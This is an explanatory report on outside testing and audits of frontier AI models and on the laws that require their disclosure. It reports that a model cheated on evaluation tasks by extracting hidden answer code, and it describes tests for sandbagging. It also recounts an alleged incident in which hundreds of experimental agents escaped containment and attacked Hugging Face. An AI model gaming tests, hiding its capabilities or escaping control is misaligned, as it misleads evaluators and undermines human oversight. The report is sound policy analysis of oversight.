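# Disclosing Outside Tests of AI Models or Requiring External Audits

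## Outside testing and published safety reports

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models often let outside organisations test a new model before its release, then publish an account of the results. They began doing this voluntarily, but California now requires the largest developers to disclose how much outsiders were involved in assessing a model's catastrophic risks. Illinois has chosen a stricter requirement, an independent audit of the developer.

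A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Legislators need a more precise definition and usually base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large-scale harm, for instance because a model helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out a major cyberattack or escapes its developer's control. California's law counts only harm that involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

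A frontier AI framework is a developer's written rules for assessing and reducing such risks. Most frameworks work in two stages, according to a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers. The developer first tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help in developing weapons of mass destruction. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds named High and, above that, Critical. Anthropic's main framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy.

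A system card is a developer's public account of a model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. A transparency report is a document that the law requires a developer to publish when it releases a frontier model, and developers often include it in the system card. The developer writes both, and in many cases it also writes the passages about what outside testers found.

### Who the testers are

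Some outside testers are nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how much work AI systems can do without human help, and SecureBio studies catastrophic biological risk. Others are firms. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, and Irregular, a security laboratory, measures how well models attack computer systems. Governments also run testing bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency.

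OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) discusses varied work by METR, SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo and the UK institute. The UK institute had GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in that release, attack a simulated corporate network. The model completed the 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. To see whether the model would hide its abilities, Apollo gave it an incentive to answer questions wrongly, and found that its accuracy did not drop.

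Before release, only the developer has the model, so an outside tester needs the developer's consent. After release, anyone with access can test it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports going back to March 2023. METR worked with the developer on twelve of them. The other three, which it produced without company involvement, all concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

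### One test, from agreement to system card

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful example because both its starting terms and its outcome are public. METR (2026) worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve whatever METR published, because OpenAI would be sharing sensitive information.

OpenAI then gave METR remote access to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version with fewer of the usual restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up Codex, its coding tool, and updated answers to a questionnaire about the company's key safety claims.

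Outside testing can move quickly, as METR's published timeline for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, shows. METR received an early version on November 4 and sent OpenAI its questions the next day. It received a newer version on November 7, and OpenAI answered the most critical questions on November 10. On November 11, OpenAI told METR to treat the newer version as final. A day later, it warned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft on November 14. Its published results come from after the warning, except where it says they are from the early version. METR also relied on assurances from OpenAI, which it assumed were true and did not verify. Among them were that training had not directly pressured the model to hide misaligned reasoning and that OpenAI knew of no evidence contradicting METR's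 core results.

The main test in both evaluations was METR's time horizon. METR collects software tasks and estimates how long each takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do them. The AI model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it was 2 hours 42 minutes.

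The method was hard to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, as METR usually does, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well outside the range the tasks can reliably measure. The estimate thus varied more than twentyfold depending on how cheating was scored, and METR declined to call any of the figures robust.

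METR still reached a conclusion by relying partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared. Those scores and the long-run trend in AI capabilities led METR to believe that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development and did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework.

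OpenAI then reviewed the report. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material but not approve conclusions about risk, and METR said the review did not lead it to change any conclusion, takeaway or tone. But METR added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not consider the evaluation robust formal oversight. METR published the report on June 26, 2026.

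Most readers will encounter METR's findings through a paragraph in the July 9 system card, which OpenAI labelled as its own summary and linked to the full report. The paragraph covers the unusual rate of cheating, METR's doubts about the time horizon and its judgement on automated research. It omits all three of the time horizon estimates, so readers can't see how unstable the measurement was. It also omits METR's warning that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, since it might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI added its own explanation that the cheating may reflect better instruction following and training meant to make the model more persistent.

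METR's judgement concerned the Critical threshold, but OpenAI makes a stronger claim in the card, that the model does not reach even High, the level below. METR's finding supports only part of that claim, and the rest depends on OpenAI's internal tests.

Anthropic handles the last step differently. METR drafts a summary, Anthropic may edit it, and METR approves the text that goes into the system card. METR (2026) described this arrangement for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, and METR (2026) did so again for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The arrangement gives the tester more control over its words, but the executive summary still leaves out a good deal. METR explained that it based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on background knowledge and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It supplemented this with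 a small number of its own tests, run over ten business days. Anthropic reduced this to one sentence in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026), writing that external testing by METR "produced findings consistent with this assessment". Anyone who read only that summary would think METR's assessment was based on testing, when it was largely a review of Anthropic's own figures.

### Why developers invite outsiders

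The Frontier Model Forum gives three functions for outside assessment, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An outsider may rerun a test, most usefully one with a surprising result or a score close to a threshold, or may ask whether a test measures the right thing. For example, a quiz about pathogens might measure the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. In a broader review, the outsider checks the whole argument from test results to the release decision for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. Reruns are expensive, and the outsider needs a nearly identical version of the model along with the exact prompts and scoring rules, which the Forum admits is often difficult to arrange.

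To check robustness, outside testers apply different methods to the same safety claim. These methods include METR's time horizon and adversarial tests, in which outsiders attack a model's safeguards with techniques a criminal might use. Agreement between two different methods supports the claim more than repeating the first method would, because the same flaw is less likely to affect both.

Supplementation adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks. OpenAI tests for practical laboratory knowledge with 60 multiple-choice questions that it created with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI runs the test and interprets the scores itself, so the outside specialists improve the test but don't check OpenAI's conclusions. SecureBio's work on GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to classify because SecureBio provided specialist knowledge and also ran its own tests. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release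 Testing Report* describes how SecureBio's scientists questioned a railfree variant by hand. According to OpenAI's summary, SecureBio concluded that the model could give substantial help to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience.

The differences matter for disclosure because the statement "outside experts took part" would be true of all this work, whether the outsider was a consultancy that helped write questions or a tester free to contradict the company.

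The Forum represents developers, and in its account they engage assessors at the times and depths they consider most useful. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a reason for outside assessment that the Forum's three functions do not quite cover. The company wants to be publicly accountable, but it holds safety evidence that it will not publish because the material could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the evidence to outsiders who can report reasoned conclusions. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access like that of an employee, and that it was working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Employee-like access goes far beyond ten business days of remote access, and it shifts the outsider's attention from the model towards the company.

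### Testing, compliance and adequacy

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, complains that practitioners and policymakers often treat auditing, red-teaming (adversarial testing) and evaluation as interchangeable, and so expect results that a given exercise cannot deliver. She recommends starting from the purpose of the exercise. She lists checking conformity with a defined requirement separately from investigating whether safeguards are adequate, and both differ from finding out what a system can do.

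In September, METR (2026) evaluated whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It used five tasks over ten business days, along with other evidence. METR said the evaluation was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

A compliance audit checks whether the developer ran the assessments that a law or its own framework requires, whether it ran them on time, and whether it acted on the results. An auditor needs records and dates at least as much as access to a model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came close to this kind of question. METR had extensive non-public data and agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning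 threshold. METR did not present its review of the risk report as a compliance audit, but a compliance auditor would have to determine whether a company had crossed a threshold it set for itself.

In an adequacy assessment, reviewers judge whether the controls are good enough, whatever the rules require. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) made this kind of judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because of the limits of the models' abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment (aims at odds with what the developer intended).

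A developer can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. It can follow every rule in a weak framework and pass a compliance audit, even though its safeguards would stop nobody. It can also skip a promised test of a model that turns out to be harmless. No score on a software task would reveal either problem.

A law that requires only the disclosure of outside testing mainly informs the public about what a model can do. It can tell them who tested the model and give them findings they can contest before anyone agrees on a standard, which is useful while the science is young. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worried that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it, because companies do not make standardised claims about loss of control that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and no settled method exists for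 measuring the risk. Audits may also leave the public with little to inspect. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under a disclosure-only law, however, a developer may still choose the tester, set the terms and write the summary, and nobody has to check whether it followed its own rules.

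## What a duty to disclose outside testing requires

California's disclosure duty comes from Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, written by state senator Scott Wiener. It became law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Act addresses outside testing in its rules for developers' frameworks and transparency reports, but neither set of rules requires a developer to allow such testing.

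Both rules apply only to large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller frontier developers must also publish a transparency report, but the report only has to include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and can leave out testing.

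### The two clauses

A large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, according to a September 11, 2025 analysis of the bill's final text by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). A company could apparently comply by writing that it relies on its own staff and brings in outsiders when it sees a need. The committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks.

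A specific promise has more legal force, because the developer must also comply with its own framework. If a company writes that an outside laboratory will test every model that crosses its biological threshold, it breaks the law when it skips the test. A company that promises nothing specific avoids this risk, so the Act gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the passage vague. A developer can also withdraw a promise, but it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days after a material change.

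Under the second clause, a large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk under the framework, the results of those assessments, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and any other steps the developer took to fulfil the framework. Illinois's law repeats the requirement about evaluators.

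Summaries of the law paraphrase that clause in different ways. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, says developers must disclose the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)". *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the law firm ZwillGen, says they must disclose "whether" evaluators were involved, and *California's SB 53*, from the policy group Future of Privacy Forum, says they must summarise the evaluators' "role". All three allow a developer to answer that there were none. They differ on how much a developer must write when there were some, since "whether" calls for a yes or no and "role" calls for a description.

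The statute uses the word "extent", which normally refers to a matter of degree, so answering only "yes" appears insufficient. But the Act gives no measure of extent, such as days, numbers of testers, kinds of access or the share of the assessments that outsiders carried out. The definitions that the committee lists also do not include "third-party evaluator", so a consultancy paid by the developer and a government institute would seem to count equally.

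The clause also doesn't cover tests that outsiders run on their own initiative after release, because it concerns outsiders' involvement in the developer's own assessments of catastrophic risk. A model that the company uses only internally doesn't require a transparency report. For internal use, the developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The Act exempts those summaries from California's public records law.

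The Act lets a developer publish the transparency report as part of its system card, so companies do not have to publish the same material twice. But the Act does not set a fixed place or format for the account of outside testing. Someone comparing two developers may therefore have to search two long documents, organised differently, to find out whether each has said anything about it.

### Redactions, false statements and penalties

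A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

These safeguards matter less for outside testing than for other subjects, because the Act requires only a summary of the extent of the testers' involvement, which leaves a developer little to redact. A developer that doesn't want to reveal how briefly the testers had the model can leave that figure out of the summary. Because this omission isn't a redaction, the developer doesn't have to mark it or justify it.

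The ban on false statements offers some protection against misleading summaries. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. A statement is exempt only if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless false claim would still break the law.

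The exception gave industry part of what it wanted. In July 2025 a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce had asked legislators to ban only intentional falsehoods, or at most intentional and reckless ones. The final wording is stricter, but it is hard to apply to descriptions of testing, because the words people naturally use for it are vague. If a developer calls two days of work "rigorous external testing", a court would have to decide what "rigorous" means in a field without settled standards, and then whether the company could reasonably have thought the word was accurate.

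Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large frontier developer, with $500 million in revenue, and a far smaller share for the companies at the frontier. The fine is therefore unlikely to deter them, though a public finding that a company had misled people about safety might.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a customer, rival or tester who thinks a company has misdescribed an evaluation can only complain to the state. The Attorney General must therefore learn of a problem that the published document may not reveal. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that without third-party verification the state might enforce the Act only in fairly egregious cases. The argument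 is persuasive for the "extent" clause, because the tester and the company are the ones who know how much access the tester had.

Company staff who work on critical safety risks can report a violation to the Attorney General, and the Act protects them from retaliation. Outside testers, such as red-teamers and auditors, had similar protection in the July text but lost it in September, according to the committee's analysis that month. A tester bound by a non-disclosure agreement, as METR was when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, may be best placed to recognize a misleading summary but have the least legal protection for reporting it.

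### How the duty shrank

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, Wiener's SB 1047, would have gone much further. It covered models that exceeded the same compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire a third-party auditor to assess their compliance with the bill, and a new state board would have set auditing standards. The public would have received redacted records, and the Attorney General could have asked for the unredacted ones.

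Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. In his veto message, which the committee quotes at length, he criticised the bill for covering only the largest models and for applying strict standards to basic uses as well as dangerous ones. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He did not object to audits in the quoted passages. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommended transparency and outside assessment.

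SB 53 returned to the subject with disclosure at its centre. The July 8, 2025 version, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised it in an earlier analysis dated July 16, did not compel outside testing either. But a developer that contracted with an outside assessor would have had to publish:

- the results of the outside assessment and the steps the developer took to address the risks it identified
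- when the assessor had access before release, and how much
- whether the assessor was independent
- any limits the developer placed on the assessment, or on what the assessor could tell the public or government officials

These facts would have let a reader judge how much weight to give an outside test. The July text also had a gap, because it covered only third parties that contracted with the developer. An agreement like METR's would presumably have counted as a contract even if neither side paid the other. The July text also required developers to state how far external bodies could reproduce their risk assessments, a requirement the September version lacks.

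The July version would also have barred developers from using contracts to stop organisations that helped them assess catastrophic risk from reporting concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority. An organisation could have reported a developer if it had reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities posed such a risk or that the developer had violated the Act's disclosure rules.

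The committee thought even this was not enough. It compared a developer that assesses itself to a student who grades their own exam, and argued that the bill needed third-party verification to achieve its aims. Wiener agreed to add annual audits starting in 2030. An independent auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, as the bill then called the framework. The auditor would also have identified passages too unclear to show whether the developer had complied. This would have discouraged the vague promises that developers benefit from making under the final Act.

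This would have been a compliance audit, not an adequacy assessment. The auditor would have had access to all the material the company produced to comply with the Act. The public would have seen little of the result, because the auditor would have sent a high-level summary to the Attorney General, who would have published only anonymised, aggregated information from it. In one respect, the public would have learned more from the July 8 disclosure clauses, because they applied to a named company and a particular model.

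The committee chose 2030 because of doubts about the auditing market. People who commented on a draft of the experts' report had called the field immature, pointing to missing standards and testers' difficulty getting access to models. The committee answered that government could help the market grow by creating demand, and it allowed four years for this.

Late in the session, legislators removed the audit requirement in the September 5 version, along with the details about access, independence and restrictions. The transparency report kept only the "extent" clause from the July requirements on outside tests. The committee warned on September 11 that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, and the Senate gave final approval on September 13, by 29 votes to 8.

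The September analysis gives one reason for all the changes, "to address opposition concerns". These include removing the audits, "simplifying" the disclosure requirements, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections and adding an exception for good-faith statements. The committee does not match each change to an objection, so the record does not show who wanted the audits removed or why. Doubts about the auditing market cannot fully explain their removal, because the 2030 start date was already a response to those doubts.

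The objections to detailed disclosure are better documented. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the committee in July that detailed transparency reports could expose business strategies and help malicious actors find weaknesses. The coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce compared the required description of security practices to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. These are reasonable objections to publishing a company's defences or the exact method of a dangerous test, but they hardly apply to the facts removed from the outside-testing clause. An attacker learns nothing useful from a statement that an assessor had two days of access or that the developer could veto its report. The July text also already allowed redactions for security and trade secrets.

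A better defence of the cuts is that they made it possible to pass the bill and kept its demands close to what companies already did. Anthropic supported the September version and told the committee that it would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. Formalising them was valuable because, as Anthropic also argued, competition might otherwise tempt companies to weaken their safety and disclosure programmes. But a law that formalises existing practice does little to improve its weaker parts, such as brief summaries of outside tests.

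The changes to the penalties were less one-sided. The committee's July amendments had set three levels. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody would have cost at most $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first offence. A knowing violation that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe would have cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $10 million after that. The September text replaced the levels with a single maximum of $1 million. This cut the maximum fine by 90%, but it also raised the limit for minor failures and removed the chance to correct them. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition called this excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

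### Three invented reports

Suppose three large developers release equally capable models on the same day. Each has assessed its own model for catastrophic risk and publishes the results in a system card. The developers differ only in their use of outside testers.

The first developer used no outside testers, and its report complies if it is honest about this. Because a large developer must summarise all four items, the safest course is to include a sentence such as "No third-party evaluators took part in these assessments." On a looser reading, which the words "if any" in Davis Wright Tremaine's guide might support, the company could say nothing, but readers would then have to guess whether any outsider had tested the model. If the company's framework had promised outside testing, admitting that there was none would satisfy the disclosure rule but also show that the company had broken its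 promise, which is a separate violation.

The second developer gave a small consultancy two days with the ordinary chat version of the model. It could write, "An external firm took part in our assessment of biological risk." If the law requires only a statement of whether evaluators were involved, that sentence is enough. If "extent" has its normal meaning, the company should also indicate scale, perhaps by saying that the firm's role was limited. Under either reading, the company need not name the firm or disclose that it paid for the work, that the testers saw only a chat window, or that they signed a non-disclosure agreement. It would be at legal risk only if it exaggerated, for example by writing that independent experts had thoroughly tested the model.

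The third developer gave its testers six weeks. They used a version of the model without safeguards, read its raw reasoning, interviewed staff and concluded that the safeguards were weak. The company must disclose the extent of their involvement, but it could try to use the second developer's sentence: "An external firm took part in our assessment of biological risk." It has a reason to say little about such a thorough evaluation, which it would want to describe in more detail if the verdict had been favourable.

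It is unclear whether the company must report the unfavourable conclusion. The Act requires it to summarise the results of the assessments it conducted under its framework. If the testers' work was part of those assessments, the summary should reflect what they found. The company might argue that the work was separate advice, but then it could hardly also cite the testers as evaluators involved in the assessment. The ban on misleading statements is probably a stronger constraint. A report that mentioned six weeks of outside testing as reassurance but left out the testers' main conclusion would be hard to defend as reasonable.

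All three developers can therefore comply. If they disclose only the minimum, readers can tell the first developer from the others, provided it states that it used no outside testers. They cannot tell the second developer's two days of chatting from the third's six weeks of investigation. Under the July 8 wording, the second would have had to reveal how little access it gave testers, and the third would have had to publish the results. The first would have been no worse off, because neither version penalises a company for keeping outside testers out.

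### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. In its July analysis, the California committee called third-party audits arguably the most important difference between that bill and SB 53, which did not yet require them. New York's bill also set a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in SB 53. Its penalties were much higher, up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for a repeat. Unlike SB 53, it did not require a transparency report for each released model.

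Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amended Act requires no audit, and its maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

It is harder to tell when New York dropped the audits. The July analysis described them as part of the bill that had passed both houses, but it cited an amended print that may not have been the version the legislature voted on. When the committee compared the two bills again in September, it did not mention audits. New York's clause may have been removed by then, or the committee may only have deleted the comparison of audits once SB 53 gained its own audit clause. The removal could have happened before the vote or in later negotiations with the governor.

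### The suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its control of experimental AI agents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* centres on an incident in July, when hundreds of agents escaped OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring people that it tested such models under strict control and constant oversight, and that the company failed to follow its internal policies.

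Both allegations resemble violations of SB 53, which bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk and requires large developers to comply with their frameworks. But the complaint's caption cites two other state laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) describes the case in the same terms.

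Despite the caption, Bonta could still bring SB 53 into the case through the Unfair Competition Law. That law covers "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices, as the *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* explains, and a plaintiff can use a violation of another statute to show that a practice was unlawful. But he has good reason not to depend on SB 53, because he would have to connect OpenAI's statements to catastrophic risk as the Act defines it, and the older laws set no such threshold of harm.

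SB 53's disclosure duties also fit the incident badly. OpenAI was testing experimental models, and the Act requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack that damaged only computer systems would have to qualify on another ground, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Under the July 8 text, a loss of control that damaged property would also have counted.

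The complaint suggests that even a regulator with legal powers can struggle to get information from a developer. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, it then refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. In a statement that Barmann quotes, OpenAI said that it had engaged constructively with the office and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified.

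The complaint's opening allegations concern containment and monitoring, not how OpenAI described the work of outside testers. A win for the state could make developers more careful about their safety claims in general, but it would probably not settle how much the word "extent" requires a company to disclose.

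## What a required external audit examines

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report on outside testing but not to arrange any. Illinois, a federal bill, a European code of practice and an agreement that six companies signed at the White House go further and call for outsiders to check the developer. These checks are often called audits, but depending on the scheme, the outsiders would examine whether a company kept its rules, whether its safeguards are good enough, what its model can do, or whether its monitoring systems work.

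### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), a news report published the same day, both give that date. *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) gives July 7, apparently by mistake.

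The Illinois General Assembly's enrolled bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines large frontier developers as California does. Each year, these developers must retain a third party "to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the Act's section on frameworks and disclosure.

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days before its audit duty starts. An auditor hired on January 1, 2028, when both duties begin, would have no history of compliance with Illinois's framework rules to examine, although most of these companies will already have a framework under California law. The Act also sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first published reports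 could appear late in 2028 or later.

An auditor would have to check more than the framework, because the same section of the Act also requires transparency reports, regular summaries to the state about risks from internal use, and truthful statements about catastrophic risk. These checks would include the developer's account of how far third-party evaluators were involved.

The audit could therefore strengthen the disclosure duty. The hypothetical developer reduced six weeks of critical outside testing to one vague sentence. An Illinois auditor could ask for the testers' contract and report, compare them with that sentence, and say whether the company had disclosed the extent of the testing. The Act gives no measure of "extent", so the auditor would have to interpret the word, but a few published audits might give it a working definition before a court did.

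The audit mostly excludes reports of critical safety incidents, because the 72-hour deadline for them is in a different section. The auditor would still look at incidents indirectly, since a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them. The drafters may have intended a broader audit, since elsewhere the Act lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law only if that law requires audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting.

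### What a compliant company could still get wrong

A developer's framework might promise that staff will test every new model for biological risk, that an outside laboratory will repeat the test if the score passes a threshold, and that a committee of executives will read both sets of results before release.

An auditor could check these promises with ordinary records: a list of releases, the test logs, the laboratory's report and the committee's minutes. If the committee met the day after the release, that would be a deviation. The Act requires the audit report to describe and explain any material deviation, give the rationale for it, and include any recommendations for improvement.

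Now suppose the committee met on time, read a warning from the laboratory that anyone could defeat the safeguards in an afternoon, and released the model anyway. Unless the framework says what the committee must do with such a warning, the company has kept all three promises, and the auditor can report that it substantially complied.

The Act does not require the auditor to run the model. It grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act, but does not mention access to the model, the company's computer systems or its staff. An auditor might argue that checking a promise to maintain a safeguard requires testing the safeguard, but the Act does not clearly entitle the auditor to do so.

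One part of the auditor's report requires more than comparing the developer's records with its promises. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including how it chooses and empowers the senior people responsible for them. An auditor could reasonably criticise a company whose head of safety has no power to delay a release. This assessment still covers only whether the company is organised to carry out its framework, not whether the framework is good.

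This limits the audit but also makes it feasible. Cotra warns that nobody has settled methods for measuring loss-of-control risk, but that matters much less for checking whether a committee met before a release date, which auditors can already do from records.

### Who may audit, and who reads the report

In Illinois, developers will choose their own auditors, and the state will not license auditors or approve them in advance. An auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Detailed standards of this kind exist for financial audits, but frontier AI auditors will have to borrow or write much of theirs.

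The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the results. The Act also forbids an audit if either party has a financial interest in the other. This clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer. Because the Act does not define a financial interest, it is less clear whether the rule excludes a consulting firm that earns most of its income from selling the developer other services. The Act also does not stop a developer from switching to a more lenient auditor the following year.

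The state would have limited ability to spot a forbidden stake in a developer on its own. Under a separate registration duty, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, but a publicly traded one only has to list owners of 50% or more. For smaller stakes in a publicly traded developer, the state would depend on the audit report, which must name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain how the auditor manages those conflicts.

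Developers may impose security rules on the auditor to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. They can require the auditor to read documents on the premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are understandable where a document describes how to defeat a safeguard against biological weapons. But they also make the audit harder to review, because an auditor who cannot keep copies of the evidence may be unable to show a regulator later why it reached its conclusion.

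Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The redaction rules are much the same as California's.

The Act gives these officials no express right to the full report. If they ask for access, the developer must grant it "with redactions". But another clause exempts any unredacted audit report they hold from the state's freedom of information law, so the drafters evidently expected officials might sometimes obtain one, perhaps through an investigation. California's complaint about OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas suggests that getting a report through an investigation could be slow.

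Illinois would still give the public more than the anonymised information that California's abandoned audit clause would have provided. Residents will be able to read a report that names the company, is signed by the lead auditor, and describes the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor saw.

An unfavourable audit report is not itself an offence, so the Attorney General would have to sue over the underlying breach, such as a company's failure to follow its framework, or over a failure to have the audit done. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act's penalty clause applies only to developers, so it does not punish an auditor that signs a careless report.

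### A federal bill with two checks

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require a similar compliance audit and add an adequacy assessment for the biggest companies. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with five original cosponsors, according to The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

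The bill sorts developers by their revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion. A very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would need the annual compliance audit, and very large developers would need both checks.

The federal bill counts spending as well as revenue, so it would cover some companies that Illinois's law does not. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion on its models but earns $100 million a year earns too little to be covered by Illinois's law. It could still build a dangerous model, and the federal bill would require it to have an audit.

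Much of the federal wording on compliance audits closely matches Illinois's, including the ban on financial interests, the rule on payment, the contents of the report and the 30 days for publication. But the federal auditor's scope and access would differ significantly. It would examine only compliance with the framework and would not have to check the transparency reports. It would have access to personnel and systems as well as documents, so it could interview the engineer who ran a test in addition to reading what the engineer wrote.

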